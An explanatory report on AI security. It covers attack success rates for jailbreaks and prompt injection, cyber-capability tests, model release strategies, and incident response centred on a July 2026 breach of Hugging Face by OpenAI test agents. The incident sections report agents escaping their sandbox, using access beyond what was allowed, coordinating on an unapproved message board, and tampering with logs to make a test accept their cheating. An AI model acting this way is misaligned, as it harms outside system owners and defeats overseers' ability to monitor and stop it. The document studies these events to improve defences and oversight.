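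According to a summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The summary adds that the test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. As quoted, 0.41% could be the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, which would mean the model was very resistant. It could also be the share of individual attempts that succeeded, in which case an attacker with 200 independent tries would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The summary's headline entry also doesn't state whether safeguards were on or who carried out the attacks.

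The next table lists the test conditions for figures where more of those conditions are known. The Gemini figures come from Kurakin and colleagues' research report, not a system card.

| Model and setting | Tries | Safeguards | Tested or reported by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, coding, tool and computer use | 15 | On | Gray Swan | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hostile third-party content | 1 | Not stated | OpenAI | 0.21% |
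| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | Off | Anthropic | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | Off | Anthropic | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Off | Anthropic | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | On | Anthropic | 57.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, harmless tool calls | 320 | Off | Google DeepMind | 34% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first among these models if they are compared by their lowest figures, and last if they are compared by their highest. The differences between settings for one model are as large as any between developers. The figures would be comparable only if the testers had used the same attacks, tasks, number of tries, safeguards and definition of success.

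Gemini 3.6 Flash is another example. With its outer defences off, attacks succeeded in 99 of Kurakin and colleagues' 100 scenarios. With them on, attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, but that test also used a weaker attacker, harmful goals and 25 tries instead of 320. These two results therefore don't show how much the outer defences contributed.

Old figures may not apply to new versions either. OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and that the company had adjusted the model's refusals in response. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model is more careful during tests than in ordinary use, its test results will overstate the protection customers get.

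### What a published figure needs

Developers do not yet report these conditions in a common form. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Some of the authors work for a company that sells such tests, but the figures above support the recommendation.

Until a common standard exists, a reader needs these details before using a figure:

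- **System.** The exact version, the date, the tools the agent could use, and which safeguards were on.
- **Goal.** What the attacker tried to achieve, and who or what judged whether an attempt had succeeded.
- **Attacker.** Whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, what the attacker knew and could see, how capable the attacker was, and whether the developer had trained the model on similar attacks.
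- **Count.** The number of scenarios, the number of tries in each, and whether the rate refers to single tries or to scenarios broken at least once.
- **Cost.** How many ordinary tasks the system completed with and without the defence.
- **Tester.** Who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether the tester could publish a bad result.

A usable statement about Maria's assistant, with invented figures, might read: "In October 2026, an outside firm that knew the filter's design attacked version 4 with all safeguards on. It tried to extract a tax return in 50 scenarios, with up to 100 revised emails in each, and succeeded in four. The assistant completed 162 of 200 ordinary tasks, compared with 180 without the filter." A buyer can calculate from this that the attack succeeded in 8% of the scenarios, and that the true rate for similar scenarios could plausibly be between 3% and 19%. The buyer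 still has to ask who paid the firm and how the assistant behaves when an attacker sends more than 100 emails.

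## Releasing a model that can find and exploit software flaws

The attack success rates in the previous section measure how well an AI system withstands attack. Before releasing a new model, a developer also has to find out how well it can attack other people's systems. A model that finds flaws for a maintainer can find the same flaws for a criminal, and it can also write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in. Defenders write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real, so removing the skill would make the model less useful to defenders.

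A criminal can get such a model by opening an account, stealing the weights or downloading one that its developer has published. A model can also do damage when nobody intends an attack. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in security simulations with the model's cyber filters switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside the limits of the test, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

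### Exercises, simulated networks and real software

The simplest measure is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a known weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. AISI's exercises range from ones for beginners to ones for experts with at least ten years of security experience. No model could complete the expert exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

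AISI also measures ability by how long an exercise would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at exercises that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But AISI had only six exercises of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so this set can no longer measure the best models accurately. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached the flag as well as whether it did.

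Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many computers. To test whether models can carry out such an attack, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. Taking over The Last Ones, a company network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a network that includes industrial equipment, and Zero Energy is the newest and hardest range.

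| Model | Network | Results published | Complete break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December 2026 | None |
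| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The two older networks were easy targets because the model started with access to them, nobody defended them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concluded in April that the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks. But AISI had not tested the model on a hardened network, and had said only that it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack one.

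AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test follows many recommended practices and that its builders did not plant a way in. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both costs are well below the $1,000 that RAND's scale allows for an amateur's operation. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that such progress changes the risk for every organisation.

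The conditions still favoured the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released version. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but that is a small sample. A model with a success rate of only 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. All the runs were also on the same network, so they provide little evidence of how often the model would break into a different one.

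Tests on real software avoid the problem of artificial targets. OpenAI tested its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber on the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers. Developers have inspected and strengthened both for years. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers using the model found 81 serious Firefox flaws that nobody had known about. They also built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, of which 588 were new. That is more than five times as many Linux exploits as a July study produced with GPT-5.6 Sol.

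OpenAI announced its own figures along with the product. They are totals, so they can't be compared with AISI's success rates. Human researchers also did an unknown share of the work. The Linux exploits require an ordinary account on the target machine, so an attacker would first need to gain access some other way. Even so, finding hundreds of new flaws in such heavily inspected code is strong evidence that the ability extends beyond laboratory exercises.

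### Choices at release

A developer whose model does well in these tests has four main options, which it can combine or use one after another.

| Choice | Who can use the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General release with misuse filters | Anyone with an account | Attackers may get past the filters, which also block some honest security work |
| Vetted defenders first | Approved companies and researchers | Everyone else waits, and a thief may steal an approved user's login |
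| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Outside defenders gain little, and theft or accidents remain possible |
| Delay | Nobody, until the developer resumes | A competitor may release a similar model anyway |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public in spring 2026. According to The Decoder, AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them to try. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI has also released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with filters, after rating its cyber ability "Critical". AISI's Zero Energy results support that rating, so the public's protection depends heavily on the filters.

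Anthropic chose vetted access for Mythos Preview, giving it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing from 7 April 2026 and widening the group in early June. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. For nine weeks, therefore, only approved users had an Anthropic model of this class.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model separate from its public one. Defenders often need to attack their own systems, and a filter can't easily tell their requests from those of criminals, so OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to refuse fewer such requests and restricted who may use it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue level for defensive tasks, such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and a Red level that also covers simulated attacks. A small group of Red customers received GPT-6 Cyber first, with the rest due to follow within weeks.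 Google's Fairwind programme similarly gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions.

Vetting customers doesn't prevent someone else from using their accounts. The attacks on LiteLLM showed how easily thieves can collect working credentials, and a stolen Daybreak Red login would be worth more than an ordinary one because its model refuses fewer requests. Developers therefore need to monitor how approved customers use the model and be able to cut off an account quickly.

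On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed its next model by six weeks to work on protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

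These decisions fit the first section's definition of security-first development, because Anthropic held back a release for security. But customers can still use the models Anthropic has already released, and competitors can carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would slow all the leading developers, but considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose on news of the pause. Investors evidently did not expect the pause to hurt the company much, so it is a weak test of how Anthropic would act if security became expensive.

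### How much of a head start defenders get

Vetted access and delay are both meant to give defenders a head start, so that they can search their software with the strongest models before attackers have anything similar and repair the worst flaws in time.

Governments and companies have called for this work to move quickly. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence. The alliance wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). It called for a response from whole organisations and society, according to Fadilpašić (2026), *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*.

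On 27 August, more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter with a similar message. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports that the signatories believed there was little time to strengthen defences, and that hospitals were among the institutions at risk.

Defenders' head start can be very short when a rival developer chooses general release. GPT-5.5 was on general sale within a month of the Mythos Preview announcement. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and later gave the figure as three, the same as the original Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised advantage was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 at least had filters, and OpenAI could ban users.

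Attackers face neither obstacle once a developer publishes a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on individual exercises. On simulated networks, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on.

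If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have caught up with it between early August and early November 2026. They would catch up with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI cautions against this kind of projection because the models of April 2026 made an unusually large jump that open models may take longer to repeat. In a joint assessment, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

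Open models can also be much cheaper. On exercises that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per exercise and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 at advertised prices, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The lower price matters most for simple attacks on many targets, since DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older Claude model on the simulated company network.

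Four to seven months is too short for defenders to repair everything. Almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A head start is still useful, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and defenders can start with the most dangerous ones. It would be more useful if developers put as much effort into getting fixes written and installed as into finding flaws.

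Defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI would favour attackers for this reason. If a criminal's agent crashes a hospital's computer, the criminal may lose nothing. But a hospital that lets its own agent change settings unsupervised risks causing the same crash, so its staff have to spend time checking the agent's work.

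### Who is left out and who profits

Vetted access favours organisations that are large, well connected or based in the right country. A hospital with old software and no security team gains little directly from Daybreak or Glasswing. It has to wait for a supplier to find and fix a flaw, then install the new version.

Defenders outside the United States can also lose access for political reasons. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer because it had no other easy way to comply. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such decisions encourage other countries to rely on open models instead. That would weaken the case for gatekeeping, since nobody can control how open models are used.

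RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give different groups different access. Its main complaint is a lack of accountability, because companies set the access levels themselves, often without published criteria or a way to appeal. Some security researchers don't know exactly what kind of access they have. Even independent evaluators, who check a model's safeguards, have no agreed standard for how much access they need. The EU's AI Act gives regulators a published legal basis for demanding access, whereas a US executive order from June offers the government early access to models above a classified threshold.

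The companies that warn about AI-enabled attacks also sell protection from them. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that businesses would spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly double 2025's $25.9 billion. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of the year, and the company had recently hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. A restricted release can also serve as advertising. RUSI notes that some observers saw the launch of Mythos as a publicity stunt.

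This interest is a reason to discount the companies' own figures and to ask whether a restriction protects the public or keeps prices high. It doesn't explain the Zero Energy results or the Five Eyes warning, which come from government bodies that don't sell models. Those sources support the claim that the danger is growing, but give less support to the companies' view that it should be up to them who gets the best tools.

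### A discovery with the method withheld

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. This procedure works badly when the flaw is in mathematics that thousands of products share.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in cryptography used across the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). No single maker can patch such a weakness. Organisations have to replace the affected methods, in this case with NIST's post-quantum standards. Cryptographers designed these standards to withstand future quantum computers. The standards rest on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses don't affect them.

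The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they found the weaknesses or give exact dates. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help others develop similar attacks. They also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

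Withholding the attack method is easier to justify here than for an ordinary flaw, because replacing cryptography takes years and attackers could use a published method throughout that time. The advice is also useful without the details, since everyone has to move to the same new standards. But without the details, organisations can't tell which of their systems to change first. If any of the weak cryptographic methods encrypt messages, an attacker could record traffic now and try to read it later.

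Outside cryptographers can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that cryptography won't suddenly collapse, but that interpretation depends on the companies' wording. The companies could have published a hash of the findings, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so outsiders could check them later.

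Secrecy may not last long either. Every other capable laboratory can learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside America also do such research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

### What attackers have done so far

Test results show what a model can do, but attackers may not have access to it or need it. The best evidence of actual use comes from the NCSC, which helps British organisations deal with attacks. In November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used agent software originally made for testing defences. Martin also links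 the most common of these programs to an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed hackers use the program.

The attackers mostly combined this software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. They did not need a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC found that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. For example, an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

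In an earlier case, in late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a closed, commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. RUSI attributes this account to Anthropic, so it has less independent support than the NCSC's reports from many victims.

In early November, the NCSC said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. That statement is consistent with its findings if attackers are using AI mainly on old weaknesses, such as exposed keys and unprotected services, which are not counted as new software flaws.

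This evidence supports the criticism that debates about access to the strongest models distract from basic security. RUSI lists login controls, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers among the neglected measures. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI can now find. The agency believes established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. When leading models reached real companies' systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, even they mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

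The Zero Energy network followed many of the recommended practices, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time. Basic measures are still the best use of most organisations' money today, but they may not be enough once attackers have models this capable. AISI's test did not include a security team watching for intruders. Such a team would have a good chance against today's attacks, because the agent software produces a lot of network activity that is easy to detect. The NCSC warns that future versions may be harder to detect.

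## Detecting a breach and responding to it

A security team can stop an intruder only if it notices the signs and someone has the authority to act on them. Incident response is the work from the first sign of a breach until the systems are safe to use again. Its steps overlap, and a team often has to return to an earlier one when it learns more.

| Step | In any breach | What an AI system adds |
|---|---|---|
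| Detect | Notice unusual activity | Watch prompts, tool use and the model's written reasoning |
| Decide | Judge how serious it is and who acts | Settle who may stop an agent, a test or a training run |
| Contain | Cut off the intruder | Stop every copy of the agent and lock up the weights |
| Revoke | Cancel exposed credentials | Include every credential that the agent's tools could reach |
| Investigate | Establish what happened | Check whether anyone altered the model or its data |
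| Notify | Tell the people affected and the authorities | Tell the owners of any outside system the agent entered |
| Repair | Fix the cause and rebuild | Retrain the model or return to an earlier copy |

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant pays 40 small refunds between 2 a.m. and 3 a.m., when it normally pays two in a night. An alert wakes the employee on call. She turns off the refund tool and cancels its credential, which stops the loss while the assistant keeps answering questions. In the morning, the staff learn from the logs that one customer had found a wording that made the assistant approve refunds just under the limit. They check whether the customer also saw other people's data, then add a limit per customer before turning the tool back on. The employee could act at once because the shop had decided beforehand that she didn't need the owner's permission.

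### Logs, altered models and running agents

An ordinary server log records who logged in and which commands ran. To investigate an agent, a team also needs the prompt, the documents the model read, each tool it used and what the tool returned. Without these, the team can't tell whether a hostile email, a customer or the model's own error caused an action. Many models also write out their reasoning (their chain of thought) before they act, which can reveal that an agent recognised an action as unauthorised and took it anyway.

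Such logs contain customers' private messages, so a company should restrict who reads them and delete them after a set time. It also has to store them where the agent can't change them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 incident described below, agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make a test accept their cheating.

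A developer can check whether an intruder altered a finished model by comparing the file's hash with one stored elsewhere. This doesn't work for a model still in training, because its weights change constantly. In that case, the developer has to go back to a copy saved before the breach, which requires knowing when the breach began.

An agent's misconduct can also change the model itself. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for cheating by probing the systems around them, which may have made the resulting model more likely to do so later. OpenAI therefore had reason to treat that model, and any others derived from it, as damaged, even though no outsider had touched the weights.

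An agent doesn't pause between the stages of an attack, so a slow response allows more damage than it would with a human intruder. Stopping one process may not be enough, because other copies of the agent may be running and earlier ones may have left material that later ones can use. At OpenAI, an agent running on a different model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. A sensible order is to cut the agent's network connection and credentials first, save a copy of the machine as evidence, and then shut it down.

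### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, to look for answers to the test. An unreleased research model carried out most of the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that the test would measure the models' full ability.

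The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to the test and advise that it need not stop |
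| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents had taken over an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
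| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. They took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In a forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first disclosure that the agents also used accounts on four other services.

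Agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Sabin (2026) points out in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that these included credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The agents caused less damage than this access allowed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An alarm designed to detect sabotage might therefore not have gone off.

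OpenAI's account of the technical events has some outside support. Hugging Face had its own records, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the findings. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined how the agents behaved, but their review did not focus on why OpenAI's staff reacted as they did, so that explanation comes mainly from OpenAI itself. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

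Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Sabin reports that Meta has also said one of its models entered real systems during testing.

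### Who may stop a test, and when

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion came on 27 June, two weeks before agents reached Hugging Face's servers. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to the test but let it continue. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so staff can easily mistake a real warning for a normal result. The person on call therefore needs a rule that doesn't depend on how alarming the activity looks. For example, any contact with a system outside the test's written limits could stop the run automatically, even if nobody has seen any harm.

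OpenAI has since given responders 30 minutes to establish that one of its most severe alerts is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to shut down all tests of a given kind at once, and wants runs to end automatically if nobody answers an alert.

The events of 19 July show how much a time limit could matter. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If OpenAI had paged someone at once and applied the new rule, the pause would have come by 12:33, over two hours before agents read the secrets. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and a team might not have classed unusual use of credentials as one.

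OpenAI now also requires automatic monitoring of the chain of thought during training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time of the incident, it monitored many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the tests involved. According to OpenAI, the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging but not a hard test. The company improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident, so a new kind of misconduct may be harder to catch.

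### Passing on early signs

People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem weeks before the breach. One team saw the message board and the internet access in late May, and responders found the board again on 27 June. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or what it meant. They mistook the agents' takeover of an internal service for a repairable fault in that service.

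OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and reported it to the software's maker. Its records list three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. A team that knew the history could have read the failed attempts as a sign that closing one flaw had not solved the problem. Before restarting a test, responders should therefore check whether agents are still trying to get out, as well as whether the last route is closed.

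Unsolved tasks were another early sign. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. Agents that could not succeed by permitted means kept looking for other ways. A developer can watch runs on such tasks more closely, or end them after a set amount of effort.

OpenAI plans to define which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Unapproved communication between agents is one of the listed triggers, so a repeat of the May observation should reach the security leaders. In August, much of this framework was still under development. The company had also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, while it tested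 its safeguards. A later section discusses what the incident implies about OpenAI's security promises.

### Credentials and copies

Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the internal service, so their agents all had the same access to it. Separate, short-lived credentials would have made it easier to identify a misbehaving job and cut off only that one. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs after the July outage.

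A company also has to replace every secret that an agent has read. Replacing and testing 956 secrets at ten minutes each would take one person about 159 hours, or four working weeks. LiteLLM's unrevoked key shows the risk of overlooking even one. A team should list in advance what each secret opens, so that it can replace the most powerful first. Credentials for monitoring tools should be among the first replaced, because an intruder who has them may be able to keep responders from seeing what is happening.

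OpenAI's clean-up also shows how hard it is to find every copy of a model. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked up its weights. On 29 July, they found and shut down another copy from the same family. An inventory of models needs to include research versions and everything derived from them, as well as the models customers use.

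### Who tells the victim

Hugging Face had to find the intrusion itself. It contained the activity, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face that day, before they were sure what had happened. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. Early contact lets the victim compare evidence and cancel credentials while the investigation continues. A response plan should name the person who contacts possible victims, and allow them to do so as soon as an outsider's credential turns up.

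Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company verified that its published software packages were clean. For public models and datasets, it found no evidence of tampering, which is a weaker assurance because incomplete records might not show tampering. The company recommended that users replace their access tokens as a precaution.

First reports are often incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI described the main model as "pre-release", and a week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype never meant for the public. The first disclosure also omitted the warnings of May and June. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that public reporting fails if changes are made silently, but not if corrections are dated. A dated correction lets outsiders compare what a company knew with what it did.

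### When filters block the defenders

Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack. To analyse the logs, it first tried leading commercial models through their APIs. The logs contained real attack commands and harmful code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, so the attack data and stolen credentials stayed inside the company. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

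Filters that hinder honest security work do more harm in an emergency, when a responder has little time to argue with a provider. But the attacking agents weren't hindered, because OpenAI had turned its filters off for the test. Hugging Face still wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures. OpenAI's later tests support that view. When the company gave models the ordinary ChatGPT setup and system prompt, their tendency to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than 100-fold.

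Providers can make this less of a problem by approving defenders before an emergency. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack, but by then Hugging Face had already had to find another model. The security training organisation SANS advises responders to test a capable open-weight model in advance, and warns that "an exception process is not a fallback". A useful rehearsal would include a log with real attack code, because a model that answers general security questions may still refuse to analyse such a log.

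The model that reads the logs also needs protection from prompt injection, because attackers write part of what it reads. It should work on a copy of the logs, with no credentials and no ability to change live systems. SANS notes that the attacking agents left behind evidence they had partly invented, so investigators should also check the model's conclusions against the original records.

### Duties to report and state investigations

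California has the first US state law aimed at the most advanced AI models. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, though not to the public, within 15 days of discovering them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why OpenAI had no duty to report the escape. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

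California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but those companies may not know whose model was responsible. KQED found no equivalent rule requiring developers to tell the public when a model escapes a test. Developers can therefore keep quiet about escapes that no outsider notices, so the number of published cases is weak evidence of how often escapes happen.

A narrower exclusion would close part of this gap. A law could exempt events that stay inside a test but require a report once a model enters someone else's system. Developers could still run dangerous tests in isolation, and the owners of outside systems would no longer depend on a developer's goodwill or their own alarms to learn of a breach.

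State attorneys general have meanwhile used their existing powers. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced that she was leading a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In its letter, the coalition also told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run them safely. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, to establish whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection laws, including the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

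California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2 October). The article also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Delaware has served a subpoena too, a year after it approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Subpoenas can bring out internal records that a voluntary report leaves out, such as the reasons for letting the test continue on 27 June, but they arrive weeks or months after a victim needed the warning.

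## Checking a supplier's certificates and product claims

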